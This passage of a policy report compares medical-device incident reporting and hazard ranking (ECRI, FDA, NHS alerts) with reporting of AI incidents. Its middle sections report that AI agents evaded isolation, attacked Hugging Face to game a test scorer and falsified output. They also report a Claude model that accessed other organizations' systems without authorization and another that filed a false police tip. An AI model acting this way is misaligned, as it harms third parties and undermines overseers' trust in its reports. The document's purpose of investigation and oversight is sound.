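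Real report counts have the same problem. In 2017 FDA's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)* put the number of reports at several hundred thousand a year, and the agency now receives more than two million. Hospitals use more devices than they did and manufacturers report more, so the increase does not mean that devices have become several times as dangerous. Similarly, the 8 million safety events in ECRI and ISMP's PSO can show how accidents happen, but not whether hospitals are getting safer.

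### Tracking AI errors in health care

The federal government once planned to use PSOs to track AI errors. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the health department to set up a program with them within a year. The program was to develop a common way of identifying clinical errors caused by AI, specify a central repository for incidents that harmed people, and share the lessons. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. When ECRI extended its own network to AI in August 2026, it said health care still had no central way to track how often these tools were wrong.

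The FDA's public database of device reports is a poor substitute. Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues looked up about 950 AI devices that the agency had authorized between 2010 and 2023. They found fewer than 1,000 reports, nearly all about a handful of products. Underreporting is a much more likely explanation than hundreds of devices making no errors. The FDA designed its reporting categories for products that break, but an AI tool may run without malfunctioning and still be less accurate for one group of patients.

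Recognizing AI's part in an accident is also difficult. Jessica Handley and colleagues read 429 reports about devices that contained AI and judged that 25% were potentially related to the AI. Another 34% lacked enough information to decide. David Lyell and colleagues studied 266 earlier reports and found that 93% involved problems with the device, often with the data going into it, and 7% involved how people used it. The use problems were about four times as likely to harm someone, and a database that records only malfunctions would miss them.

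Recalls are better evidence than incident reports, because someone has at least confirmed a fault. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins and colleagues found that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled a total of 182 times by late 2024, most often for wrong diagnoses or measurements. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization. An evaluator that waits a year to collect reports would therefore miss the period when it could do a lot of good.

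ECRI's extension covers much more than the FDA's database. Staff can report suspected errors by AI scribes and chatbots, which the FDA may not regulate as devices, as well as mistakes caught in time. *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) covered the launch on August 26. It is too early to know how many reports have come in.

ECRI supported the launch with its survey of 124 people, in which 31% said they had seen an AI output they believed was wrong and 35% were unsure. The share would be 66% if everyone who was unsure had seen one. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points, and people who answer a patient-safety organization's survey about AI are probably more worried than average.

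Only about 11 respondents (9%) said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Their answers suggest that such errors occur, but we can't tell how often, because nobody counted how many times the respondents' hospitals had used the tools.

Investigating an incident is also harder with AI than with a pump. The nurse can lock the pump in a cupboard until an engineer arrives, but by the time someone investigates a scribe, its vendor may have deleted the recording and changed the model. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) draws on accident reporting in aviation and medicine to work out what investigators need when the AI is an agent, meaning it takes actions on its own. The cause may lie in the system, in its circumstances (for example, an email with hidden malicious instructions) or in its reasoning, such as a misunderstood request. To tell these apart, the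 paper recommends that developers and deployers keep activity logs, documentation and details of the tools the agent used, and give them to investigators on request. Scribe vendors have little reason to keep evidence of their own mistakes unless required to, so hospitals could put the same requirement into their contracts.

### Public databases of AI incidents

Outside medicine, the best-known collections of AI incidents rely heavily on the news. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1499* describes a lawyer who used Anthropic's Claude to draft a court motion and filed a version with quotations that did not appear in the cited cases. Court filings are public and opposing lawyers check them, so this kind of mistake gets noticed. Journalists are unlikely to see a symptom invented by an AI scribe, because medical records are private.

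The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that includes possible hazards as well as incidents. One entry, *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (OECD, 2026), describes laboratory simulations in which Claude resorted to blackmail and cheating. No real-world harm occurred, as the entry's AI-generated summary acknowledges. Such entries are useful for finding new dangers, but a graph that counted them with real accidents would reflect publicity as much as harm.

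These databases are free and public, while ECRI's is mostly not. But they collect incidents that are already known, and their editors usually cannot question the person who saw the failure, examine the system or get confidential information from the developer. Those steps make an ECRI report stronger evidence than an anecdote.

### Legal duties to report

Some AI developers must now report serious incidents to governments. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states that have enacted such requirements for the most advanced models. The reporting rules for medical devices are a useful comparison.

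| Rule | Who reports | What they report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA device rules | Manufacturers | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would probably cause them if repeated | 30 days, or five working days in urgent cases |
| FDA device rules | Hospitals | Deaths and serious injuries | 10 working days |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Frontier developers | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
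| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, since August 2025 | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the code of practice |

California defines incidents narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. The state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). An equivalent of the FDA's malfunction rule would probably have covered the attack, because the same behavior aimed at a hospital or a power company could kill people.

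California is considering recommendations to widen incident reporting and give the state power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state will also need people who can read the reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists the triage of incident information among the choices that California still has to make. ECRI's weekly meeting would be a reasonable model, because without a similar meeting a wider reporting duty would produce more reports and nobody would connect them.

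### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The most thorough outside investigation of an AI incident so far is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on August 26, 2026. OpenAI invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to study the attack. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but returned twice after raising questions about the data and spent six days there in total.

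OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. The investigators also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. At first, OpenAI provided only about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this selection, OpenAI provided nearly all the transcripts of agents that had used the main message board. The second batch greatly improved the evidence, because a sample chosen for signs of an attack would make the agents look more single-minded than they were.

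About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them, rather than to steal the answers. Many had impossible tasks, since the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be broken into in the required way. When agents could not succeed honestly, they looked for ways to cheat. The task's design made this misbehavior more likely, just as ISMP often finds that design contributes to medication errors.

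Agents deliberately falsified output in at least 7% of the transcripts. The cases METR found were small, obvious experiments, but they illustrate that an AI agent can falsify evidence investigators rely on. ECRI does not have this problem with medical devices such as pumps, although their logs may be incomplete.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators could not read everything and relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors, tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and produced more than a thousand pages that were hard to check. METR saw no sign that it lied but was not confident it could tell. Using another developer's model for part of the work would have been a useful check, but OpenAI would have had to allow its confidential data into a competitor's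 system.

METR took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models. OpenAI, the company under investigation, thus supplied the evidence, the main analytical tool and the computing power. It could also redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms, and it limited direct quotations from agents' reasoning to thirty. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the text notes it.

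The investigation's scope was a more serious restriction. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists what the agreement left out, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended and whether the planned fixes would help. A hospital would ask these questions first about a dangerous pump. The agreement also excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The investigation provided good evidence about what the agents did and why, but not about whether it could happen again.

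Some warning signs predated the attack. According to Greenblatt, OpenAI later said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. A system for reporting and investigating near misses might have prompted someone to act on this. But reports don't always lead to action. The hospital where Joel Nobel worked had been told about its faulty defibrillator several times before the child died.

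METR has since asked developers to log such incidents routinely and let independent researchers lead or review inquiries into the most serious ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that investigators would want to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. METR had already documented 44 incidents across major developers in which agents acted against their users' intentions. A full inquiry could take months, so developers would need a way to choose the few incidents that warrant one.

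One reader, commenting on LessWrong under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms "extremely restrictive" and asked for the kind of access given to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American plane crashes and can compel companies to hand over evidence. METR depends on invitations from developers, and it admits that concern about discouraging future invitations affected some decisions during drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with legal powers would not have had to make that trade-off.

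Outside scrutiny can still help before anyone writes a report. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. While preparing material for METR in August, the company found a batch of transcripts that the first scan had missed. SecurityWeek reports that this batch contained a fourth case.

### The false police tip

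On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 told the Philadelphia police that it might have information about an unsolved murder, though it had none. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for tips. The instructions told Claude never to log in, enter personal data or buy anything, but did not forbid submitting forms, according to *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Hutchinson, 2026).

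The police website had marked the tip as spam, and homicide investigators never saw it. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the incident, on September 28, and another nine to tell the police, on October 7, for a total delay of 81 days. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident unacceptable.

A strict reporting deadline would therefore have shortened the delay by at most nine days. California's 15-day limit starts only when the developer discovers an incident, and this incident would not have qualified anyway. To shorten the other 72 days, Anthropic would have needed to check what its agents were doing on live websites or keep them off such sites.

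The police could not have reported the incident, because the message looked as if it came from a person. Hugging Face was in a similar position. OpenAI realized that its own models were responsible at least a week after the trouble began, and by then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI. A nurse can see which pump failed, but the victim of an AI agent may not know that an AI was involved, let alone whose it was. A reporting network for agents will therefore need developers to search their own logs, as well as reports from victims.

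Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic eventually told every government agency involved in its incidents and briefed the White House. Anthropic also published its findings, as OpenAI had done in September with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior. Such disclosures let outsiders learn from mistakes they could not have discovered themselves, but the companies choose what to publish.

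### Should AI reports have a legal privilege?

AI developers have reasons to want the kind of legal protection that PSOs provide. After the Hugging Face attack, a nonprofit sued OpenAI, which said the case had no merit. A company that expects lawsuits may write down less about its failures and share less with METR or its competitors. Agents from different companies have misbehaved in similar ways, so one developer's frank account could help another avoid the same mistake.

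But the PSO privilege protects hospitals and other health providers, not device manufacturers. A pump manufacturer has to report serious injuries to the FDA, and the public can read most of those reports. Giving AI developers a privilege over their own incident files would be more like letting the manufacturer keep complaints about its pumps secret.

For about twenty years, the FDA let some medical device manufacturers report certain known problems in summaries that did not appear in its public database. In 2019, Christina Jewett of Kaiser Health News revealed that the public database showed 84 injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers for 2016, while nearly 10,000 malfunction reports had gone into a hidden one. A surgeon who searched the public records would have concluded that staplers rarely failed. The FDA ended the program in 2019 and released the data.

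A hospital or law firm that reports an AI error is in much the same position as a hospital that reports a faulty pump, so a PSO-style privilege makes sense for organizations that deploy AI. Hospitals already have this privilege for analysis they send to a PSO. A report to ECRI's Problem Reporting Network may be protected only by ECRI's promise of confidentiality, so a hospital worried about a lawsuit would do better to use a PSO as well.

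Aviation is a better model for developers. The NTSB publishes the facts of a crash. Victims can still sue, but American law bars people from using the NTSB's conclusions about the cause in suits for damages. Pilots can also report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. To encourage reporting, the aviation regulator usually imposes no penalty on pilots who report within ten days, unless the violation was deliberate or involved a crime or an accident.

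An AI version of this privilege could protect a developer's analysis of an incident once the developer had given the logs to an independent investigator and told the people affected. The protection would lapse if the developer missed a deadline for either. Under this rule, Anthropic could have frankly discussed why its instructions did not rule out web forms, but it could not have used the privilege to avoid telling the Philadelphia police.

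## Spotting and ranking emerging hazards

Hospitals cannot act on every report at once, so somebody has to decide which dangers they should deal with first. ECRI has done this every year since 2008 in its Top 10 Health Technology Hazards. The list covers general dangers, such as tubing that fits the wrong port.

### How ECRI chooses ten hazards

ECRI's engineers, scientists and clinicians nominate topics based on accident investigations, laboratory tests, hospital visits, research papers and problem reports. In *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care*, Blum says they also draw on surveys of members. Outside advisers and staff from across ECRI then vote for their top ten. According to ECRI's *Top 10 Health Tech Hazards for 2023*, an internal committee examines the votes, debates each topic and makes the final choice.

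In its brief for 2026, ECRI listed six factors that it weighs:

- Severity: could the hazard cause serious injury or death?
- Frequency: how often does it occur?
- Breadth: will many facilities face it, or could one failure affect a great number of people?
- Insidiousness: is the problem hard to recognize, and could it cause further errors before anyone notices?
- Public profile: is it likely to attract publicity, or the attention of regulators and accreditors?
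- Preventability: can people do something practical about it now?

Preventability is the only required criterion. A preventable hazard can make the list by meeting any one of the other five, so in principle a rare and mild hazard could qualify because it was in the news.

ECRI's early lists relied more on incident reports. 24x7 Magazine's *ECRI Institute Issues Ten Top Health Technology Hazards for the New Year* described the 2010 list as based on staff analysis and on how common and severe the reported incidents were. ECRI now says its entries are not necessarily the most frequent or most severe problems. This approach makes sense for a warning, because a new technology has few reports and report counts are a poor guide to risk. But it also makes the ranking harder to check, since the public brief contains no votes, scores or weights.

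The weights can greatly affect the ranking. In 2026 ECRI ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first and tubing misconnections fifth. A nurse might, for example, attach a feeding tube to a line that runs into a vein, an error that has killed patients. Connectors that fit only the correct line are on sale, but American hospitals have been slow to adopt them. The scores below are invented and range from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

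| Illustrative example | Chatbot misuse | Tubing misconnections |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 3 | 5 |
| Frequency | 4 | 2 |
| Breadth | 5 | 4 |
| Insidiousness | 5 | 2 |
| Public profile | 5 | 2 |
| Preventability | 2 | 5 |
| Average, equal weights | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Average without public profile | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Average with severity and preventability counted three times | 3.4 | 4.0 |

With equal weights, chatbots rank first by a wide margin. Most of that lead disappears without the publicity score, and a hospital that cares mainly about deaths it can prevent should address the tubing first. ECRI's voters probably each apply their own weights without writing them down, so the published order is an average of different opinions about what matters.

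### Horizon scanning

The hazard list covers technology that people already use, while horizon scanning looks for technology that is not yet in use and assesses its benefits and costs as well as its dangers.

From 2010 to 2015, ECRI ran a federal program for AHRQ to find drugs, devices and other innovations that might reach American patients within about three years. Its analysts searched trial registries, company announcements, conference papers and the trade press. They wrote a short profile of each promising innovation and sent it to several experts with different backgrounds, such as doctors, researchers and hospital managers. The experts rated how much it might change patients' health, costs and how hospitals organize care, and ECRI reported on the innovations with the highest potential impact. The analysts reviewed more than 20,000 leads and tracked roughly a tenth of them.

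ECRI later set up a similar system for the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute, a nonprofit that Congress created to fund comparisons of treatments. The system's raters included patients and carers.

Nine European countries founded the International Horizon Scanning Initiative in 2019 for a narrower purpose, to prepare for expensive new medicines. It keeps a shared database of medicines in development and picks out those likely to have a large effect on treatment or budgets. A health ministry that knows a costly drug is two years away has time to negotiate the price and plan for the patients who will need it.

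These programs work because medicines are developed slowly and their trials are publicly registered. AI developers do not register their training runs or announce every model they use internally. A scan of medical products would also have missed ChatGPT, because nobody designed it for medicine.

### AI on ECRI's lists

| List | Place | AI entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | – | None |
| 2021 | 8th | AI in diagnostic imaging |
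| 2022 | 7th | AI-based reconstruction that can distort images |
| 2023 | – | None |
| 2024 | 5th | Insufficient governance of AI in medical technologies |
| 2025 | 1st | Risks with AI-enabled health technologies |
| 2026 | 1st | Misuse of AI chatbots |

The first two entries were about specific technical problems. The 2021 entry was about the risk that imaging tools would misrepresent certain groups of patients (Becker's Hospital Review, *Top 10 health technology hazards for 2021, ranked by ECRI Institute*). The 2022 entry was about software that turns a scanner's raw data into an image, which may be inaccurate.

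AI then rose in the ranking partly because the entries became broader. ECRI's *Artificial intelligence tops 2025 health technology hazards list* included tools for documentation and scheduling as well as diagnosis. The category "AI" covers tools used in far more hospitals than "AI image reconstruction" does, so it scores higher for breadth even if no single tool has become more dangerous. If ECRI had split the 2025 entry into three, each part would probably have ranked lower.

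ECRI and ISMP also publish a separate list of patient-safety concerns, which includes problems such as staff shortages and the closure of rural hospitals. AI governance ranked second on this list in 2025, according to ECRI's *Ensuring Safe AI Use in Healthcare*, and the use of AI in diagnosis ranked first in 2026. The American Hospital Association's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026) says the 2026 list drew on input from senior healthcare executives. AI's first place on both lists is weaker evidence than two independent rankings would be, because the same organization compiles both, partly from the same reports.

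ECRI ranked AI first on its 2026 hazard list without knowing how often it harms patients, and seven months after the list came out, ECRI was calling for more data on AI errors. Device recalls do not supply that data. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that manufacturers had recalled 40 of 691 devices a total of 113 times, but some of those recalls were unrelated to AI (one was for low battery life). Device recalls also do not cover general chatbots, which are not medical devices.

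The case for putting chatbots first therefore depends mostly on how many people use them. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* cites an OpenAI estimate that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. If its answers harmed one in 100,000 of them, more than 400 people would be harmed each day. Nobody knows whether that rate is close to right, or how many people the answers help, but the number of users justifies a warning before better data arrive.

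### Did the warnings come early?

Ransomware, in which criminals lock an organization's computers and demand payment, looks like ECRI's most impressive prediction. AHRQ PSNet's *Health tech hazards* (2024) reports that it was sixth on the 2024 list, which Healthcare IT News covered on February 1. Three weeks later, an attack shut down Change Healthcare, which processes insurance claims for much of the American health system. Wicklund (2024) noted how soon the attack had followed in *AI Tagged as the Top Tech Hazard of 2025*.

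However, three weeks is too short for a hospital to do much, and cybersecurity was not new to the list. In *Déjà Vu in Healthcare Tech Hazards*, Schabacker counts eight consecutive lists that included it, up to 2025. The run began with the 2018 list, published months after the WannaCry attack disrupted British hospitals. Because cybersecurity was listed every year, any later attack in that period was bound to follow a listing.

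Contaminated endoscopes are a better example. They were on ECRI's 2010 list and came third in 2011, according to Imaging Technology News' *Top 10 Health Technology Hazards List Released*. In 2015 American hospitals disclosed outbreaks of drug-resistant bacteria spread by duodenoscopes, a type of endoscope that doctors pass through the mouth into the small intestine. A Senate investigation later counted at least 250 infected patients worldwide between 2012 and 2015. ECRI had identified the danger years earlier, but careful cleaning would not have been enough, because some of the duodenoscopes stayed contaminated even when staff followed the manufacturer's instructions.

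Other entries came after problems had already made the news. CT radiation was fourth on the 2010 list, and Marion's *ECRI identifies top 10 health technology hazards for 2010* linked the concern to an October report that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had given more than 200 patients far too much radiation. Surgical staplers topped the 2020 list, months after Jewett revealed the FDA's hidden malfunction reports. Such entries are not early warnings, but they can still be useful because a hospital may read about a scandal elsewhere without checking its own equipment.

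Monitors sound so many false alarms that staff stop responding to them. When ECRI ranked alarm hazards second in 2011 and first in 2014, it was warning hospitals about a problem that was already killing patients. According to *The influence of patient characteristics on the alarm rate*, the Joint Commission received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents between 2009 and 2012, 80 of them fatal.

Several entries from 2021 have not returned, including imported masks, ultraviolet disinfection devices and 3D-printed devices made for individual patients. The first two were urgent largely because of the pandemic. No well-known wave of injuries from 3D-printed devices followed, so that warning may have been premature, or hospitals may have acted on it.

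A hazard that drops off the list has not necessarily gone away, as ECRI itself points out. Loss of computer records was fifth in 2011 but missing from the 2012 list. CareCloud's *Top Health Technology Hazards* asked ECRI why, and by 2014 a similar entry was in fourth place. Misconnected tubing was sixth in 2011 and fifth in 2026, despite the safer connectors. *A top ten list that indicts industry* (2013), on the blog Running Hospital, blamed hospital leaders for such repeat entries because better working practices could greatly reduce most of the hazards. On that view, a repeat entry reflects more poorly on the hospitals than on ECRI's foresight.

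Nobody appears to have measured how accurately the lists predict harm, and their format makes this almost impossible. For example, the entry "Misuse of AI chatbots" comes with no probability, deadline or agreed measure of harm. Accuracy is also hard to measure because a successful warning would prevent the accidents that might have confirmed it.

ECRI could make part of the list testable by attaching forecasts. For example, it might give a 70% chance that at least five American hospital systems will lose access to patient records for more than 24 hours in 2027. After several years, outsiders could check whether events ECRI had called 70% likely happened about 70% of the time. They could also check whether ECRI's choices did better than a simple alternative, such as repeating the previous year's list.

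### A list that is also publicity

The list also advertises ECRI. ECRI's announcement of the 2022 list came with ready-made social media posts and a hashtag. The free brief leaves out the detailed steps for reducing each risk, which ECRI provides to members. According to Infection Control Today's *ECRI Institute Releases Top 10 Health Technology Hazards Report for 2013* (2012), readers had to register to download the free version. Registration presumably gave ECRI the names of potential customers. The blog Health Care Renewal (2010) noted that ECRI wanted others to link to its registration page instead of republishing the report.

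This gives ECRI a reason to prefer hazards that are new and likely to make headlines. ECRI's *2021 Top 10 Health Technology Hazards Executive Brief* promoted that year's topics as "all new", although the old hazards remained. Because public profile is one of the six factors, a hazard can rank higher partly because journalists already find it interesting.

ECRI can reasonably reply that a warning only protects patients if people read it. Hospital managers also need to prepare for problems that regulators and reporters will ask about. Much of the 2026 list is dull, too. It includes cleaning instructions and the quality of water for sterilizing instruments, which an organization that cared only about headlines would have left out.

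That is a better argument for the choice of ten topics than for their order. The first topic gets most of the press coverage, so the temptation to let publicity influence the ranking is greatest there. Publishing the vote totals, along with a second ranking that ignores public profile, would let readers see whether publicity had decided the top place.

### Scanning for hazards in general-purpose AI

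The closest equivalents for general-purpose AI measure or review risks without ranking them. The UK AI Security Institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and based on two years of its own tests, found among other things that leading models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Like horizon scanning, such trends can reveal a danger before it harms anyone. But they show what a model can do, and the harm also depends on who uses it and how well potential victims defend themselves.

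The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews existing research. More than 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries nominate members of its advisory panel. The report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, and explains how strong the evidence is for each. It makes no policy recommendations.

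ECRI gives readers a clear ranking with little evidence behind it, whereas Bengio's review provides a great deal of evidence but doesn't rank the risks. Governments that disagree about AI can more easily endorse a review than a ranking. But an official with money for three projects still has to rank the risks, and will probably do it with less expertise than went into the review.

### Is once a year enough?

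Bengio's team decided that an annual report was too slow because important changes were happening within months. It published two shorter updates, in October and November 2025, between its first full report in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. ECRI can take even longer than a year between lists. Its 2026 list came about 13 months after its 2025 list, which was published in early December 2024.

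A slow cycle can miss emerging hazards. For example, the 2023 list came out in the same winter as ChatGPT and had no AI entry. Chatbots reached first place three years later, when tens of millions of people were already asking them about their health.

A yearly list still suits hazards that come from human habits. A developer may correct a chatbot's mistake about electrode pads in the next version, but people will probably keep trusting confident answers for much longer. ECRI handles urgent device faults through separate alerts during the year. An AI evaluator could similarly publish an update whenever a model passed a test for a dangerous capability, or whenever a third organization reported the same kind of failure.

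### Rare catastrophes and everyday errors

A general list of AI hazards would also have to compare very different kinds of harm. Suppose that AI scribes make 200,000 serious errors a year and one in 10,000 of these kills a patient, causing 20 deaths a year. Suppose also that each year there is a one in 1,000 chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 100,000 people. That averages 100 deaths a year, so the attack should rank higher. If the chance is one in 10,000, the average is 10 deaths a year and the scribes should rank higher.

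We cannot tell from experience which probability is right. The chance of seeing no such attack in 50 years is about 95% under the first probability and 99.5% under the second, so going that long without one would be consistent with either. The ranking has to depend on expert judgment, tests of what models can do, and studies of how an attack might work.

On a five-point scale like the one in the earlier example, a hazard that kills one patient at a time and one that kills 100,000 people at once would both score 5 for severity, and the second would rank lower because it is rarer. A better scale would make each extra severity point mean ten times as many deaths per event, and each extra frequency point mean ten times as many events. Adding the two scores would then be equivalent to multiplying the number of events by the deaths in each.

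Even with a better scale, a single ranking would look more precise than it is. Britain's National Risk Register, the government's public list of major emergencies, plots each on a grid of likelihood against impact. AI evaluators could do the same for catastrophic risks, showing a range of probabilities for each, and rank everyday errors separately using reports and local tests. The two lists would also have different readers, since a hospital's safety officer can do a lot about an error-prone AI scribe but almost nothing about an attack that kills 100,000 people.

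## Getting hospitals to act on findings

ECRI and ISMP can't order a hospital to act. Their warnings protect patients only if somebody in the hospital acts on them, and the people who read them usually have plenty of other work. An evaluator can make action more likely by getting the warning to a named person, influencing what the hospital buys next, or persuading an accreditor, regulator, employer or insurer to press the hospital.

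### Alerts that somebody has to answer

In April 2004, England's health department launched the Safety Alert Broadcast System. It emailed each alert to a named liaison officer in every NHS trust (trusts run public hospitals or other health services). The officer had to confirm receipt, decide whether the alert was relevant, pass it to the right managers and report when the trust had finished the work. Alerts normally had separate deadlines for starting and finishing the work.

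*A Multi-Method Study of the Uptake of Advice, Directives and Guidelines* (Lowson, Lankshear and colleagues, 2007) followed 11 alerts from the health department to the wards. In large hospitals, the alerts nearly always reached senior managers. But wards typically kept one printed copy in a folder, and hardly anyone checked who had read it. Some family doctors deleted the emails unopened because the subject line began with the name of the alert system instead of the danger.

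The liaison officers also had to rely on what managers told them. They recorded work as complete when a manager said it was, and sometimes when the trust had only decided what to do. When officers said they had audited an alert, they usually meant that every manager had replied. The system tracked correspondence well, but it could not show whether nurses were doing anything differently.

By March 2007 the system had sent 287 alerts, about two a week, including one about keeping helicopter landing pads clear. Complying with some alerts also created new dangers. One mental health trust replaced its curtain rails with collapsible ones to prevent suicides, and its medical director said rails had since fallen on people's heads three or four times. A trust that is slow to comply may therefore have a good reason.

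Action against Medical Accidents, a British charity, has repeatedly counted the cases in which a trust had not reported finishing the work required by a patient-safety alert by the deadline. Its 2010 report covered 53 alerts, and *An organisation losing its memory* (Cousins, 2020) gives the totals since then.

| Date | Overdue responses from trusts |
|---|---|
| February 2010 | 2,124 |
| August 2011 | 455 |
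| January 2014 | 141 |
| March 2019 | 64 |
| July 2019 | 35 |

The first figure means that about 40 trusts were late with the average alert. The later decline is large, but it may partly reflect the health service issuing fewer alerts, and the figures rely on trusts' own reports. Based on a regulator's limited checks, Action against Medical Accidents (2011) considered it very likely that some trusts had declared alerts complete when they were not. In 2019, after new accidents or fresh audits, some trusts reopened alerts they had already signed off, and their figures looked worse because they had reported honestly.

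Trusts that ignored alerts faced few consequences. In another check, Action against Medical Accidents found that Southend University Hospital had seven overdue alerts, two of them more than five years late. Neither the regulator nor the bodies that paid for the hospital's services had sent a formal warning, and the hospital's board had never discussed the problem. In 2019, Southend was the only one of 44 trusts with overdue alerts that did not answer the charity's questions.

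A little outside attention seems to help. Three trusts told Lowson and colleagues that a phone call from a national official had prompted them to act quickly. In March 2019, more than half of the overdue responses concerned a single recent alert. Overdue responses to all other alerts fell from 27 to 16 by July, after the charity had written to the trusts. Most of those had been overdue since 2016 or 2017. There was no comparison group, and some trusts would have finished anyway, but contacting them takes very little effort.

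American hospitals have no national system like this. Many buy software that matches recalls to their list of equipment, assigns each recall to an employee and sends reminders until that person records what they did. ECRI sold such a service until it spun off Staritas. ECRI quotes a recall coordinator who says the service made her hospital much more efficient, but nobody appears to have published American figures comparable to the English ones.

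### Buying decisions

A hospital is much easier to influence when it is about to buy pumps than when it already owns them. A small committee makes the decision and needs the information at that moment, and its choice affects every ward without anyone having to learn a new habit. A 2004 English alert used purchasing to reduce the risk from methotrexate, a drug that can kill patients who take it too often. Among other measures, it told trusts to buy tablets whose strengths patients could tell apart by shape.

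The main limitation is the time hospitals take to replace equipment. If a hospital replaces a tenth of its pumps each year, even a rating that fully convinces buyers will leave half of the old pumps in use after five years. Bad ratings can work faster if the manufacturer responds by withdrawing or fixing the product, as happened with the resuscitators in 1971.

Hospitals can also pay ECRI to redesign how they work. ECRI says its changes to sepsis care in one multi-state health system saved an estimated 700 lives and about $30 million. This example shows the kind of work ECRI sells, but the figures are weak evidence of its results because ECRI did not explain in its announcement how it made the estimate or what would have happened without the changes.

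### Adoption by an accreditor or regulator

The Joint Commission's backing gives a recommendation more weight, especially if its inspectors check whether hospitals follow it. In 1998 the Commission began publishing alerts about serious accidents. According to its *Sentinel Event Alert* page, hospitals should "consider" the alerts' suggestions or find reasonable alternatives. By 2003 the Commission had issued more than two dozen alerts, but its inspectors did not specifically check whether hospitals followed them.

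In *Patient Safety*, O'Leary (2003), then the Commission's president, told a Senate committee that this had not been enough and that organizations respond best to "what they know is going to be externally measured". The Commission therefore introduced six National Patient Safety Goals in January 2003, each with one or two recommendations that inspectors would check.

A regulator can also adopt an evaluator's advice. Vincristine, a cancer drug, should go into a vein and almost always kills the patient if a doctor injects it into the spine. The first item on ISMP's list of best practices (2024) is for hospitals to dispense vincristine in a small bag of fluid, which is hard to connect to a spinal needle, and never in a syringe. Pharmacy Times' *Implement These 3 Targeted Best Practices* reports that in 2020 the FDA removed the syringe from the drug's official instructions. Hospitals can still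 depart from those instructions, but they would find it hard to justify this after an accident.

### Concentrated potassium chloride

Potassium chloride treats low potassium. Staff have to dilute the concentrate first, because injecting it undiluted into a vein can stop the heart. The concentrate often came in containers that looked like those for salt water, which nurses use all day to flush lines and dissolve drugs. *Keep close tabs on your KCl* (1998) put accidental deaths in the United States at five to ten a year.

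Some hospitals had already found a solution. *Potassium, Epi Removed to Prevent Accidental Misuse* (Brauer and Rendell-Baker, 1990) describes a hospital where a patient had died after receiving potassium chloride instead of a diuretic. The staff could not think of any situation in which a ward or operating room would need potassium chloride concentrate immediately, so the hospital withdrew the vials and had its all-night pharmacy prepare diluted solutions.

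In its first alert, in February 1998, the Joint Commission advised hospitals to take concentrated potassium off the wards. In *Glut of medication errors focuses pharmacists on event reporting*, a Commission official credited the alert with a "substantial decrease" in potassium accidents but gave no figures. The decline seems to have begun before 2003, when inspectors began checking for removal under the safety goals. Leape and Berwick (2005), in *Five Years After To Err Is Human*, listed fewer potassium deaths among the small but real improvements in American hospitals.

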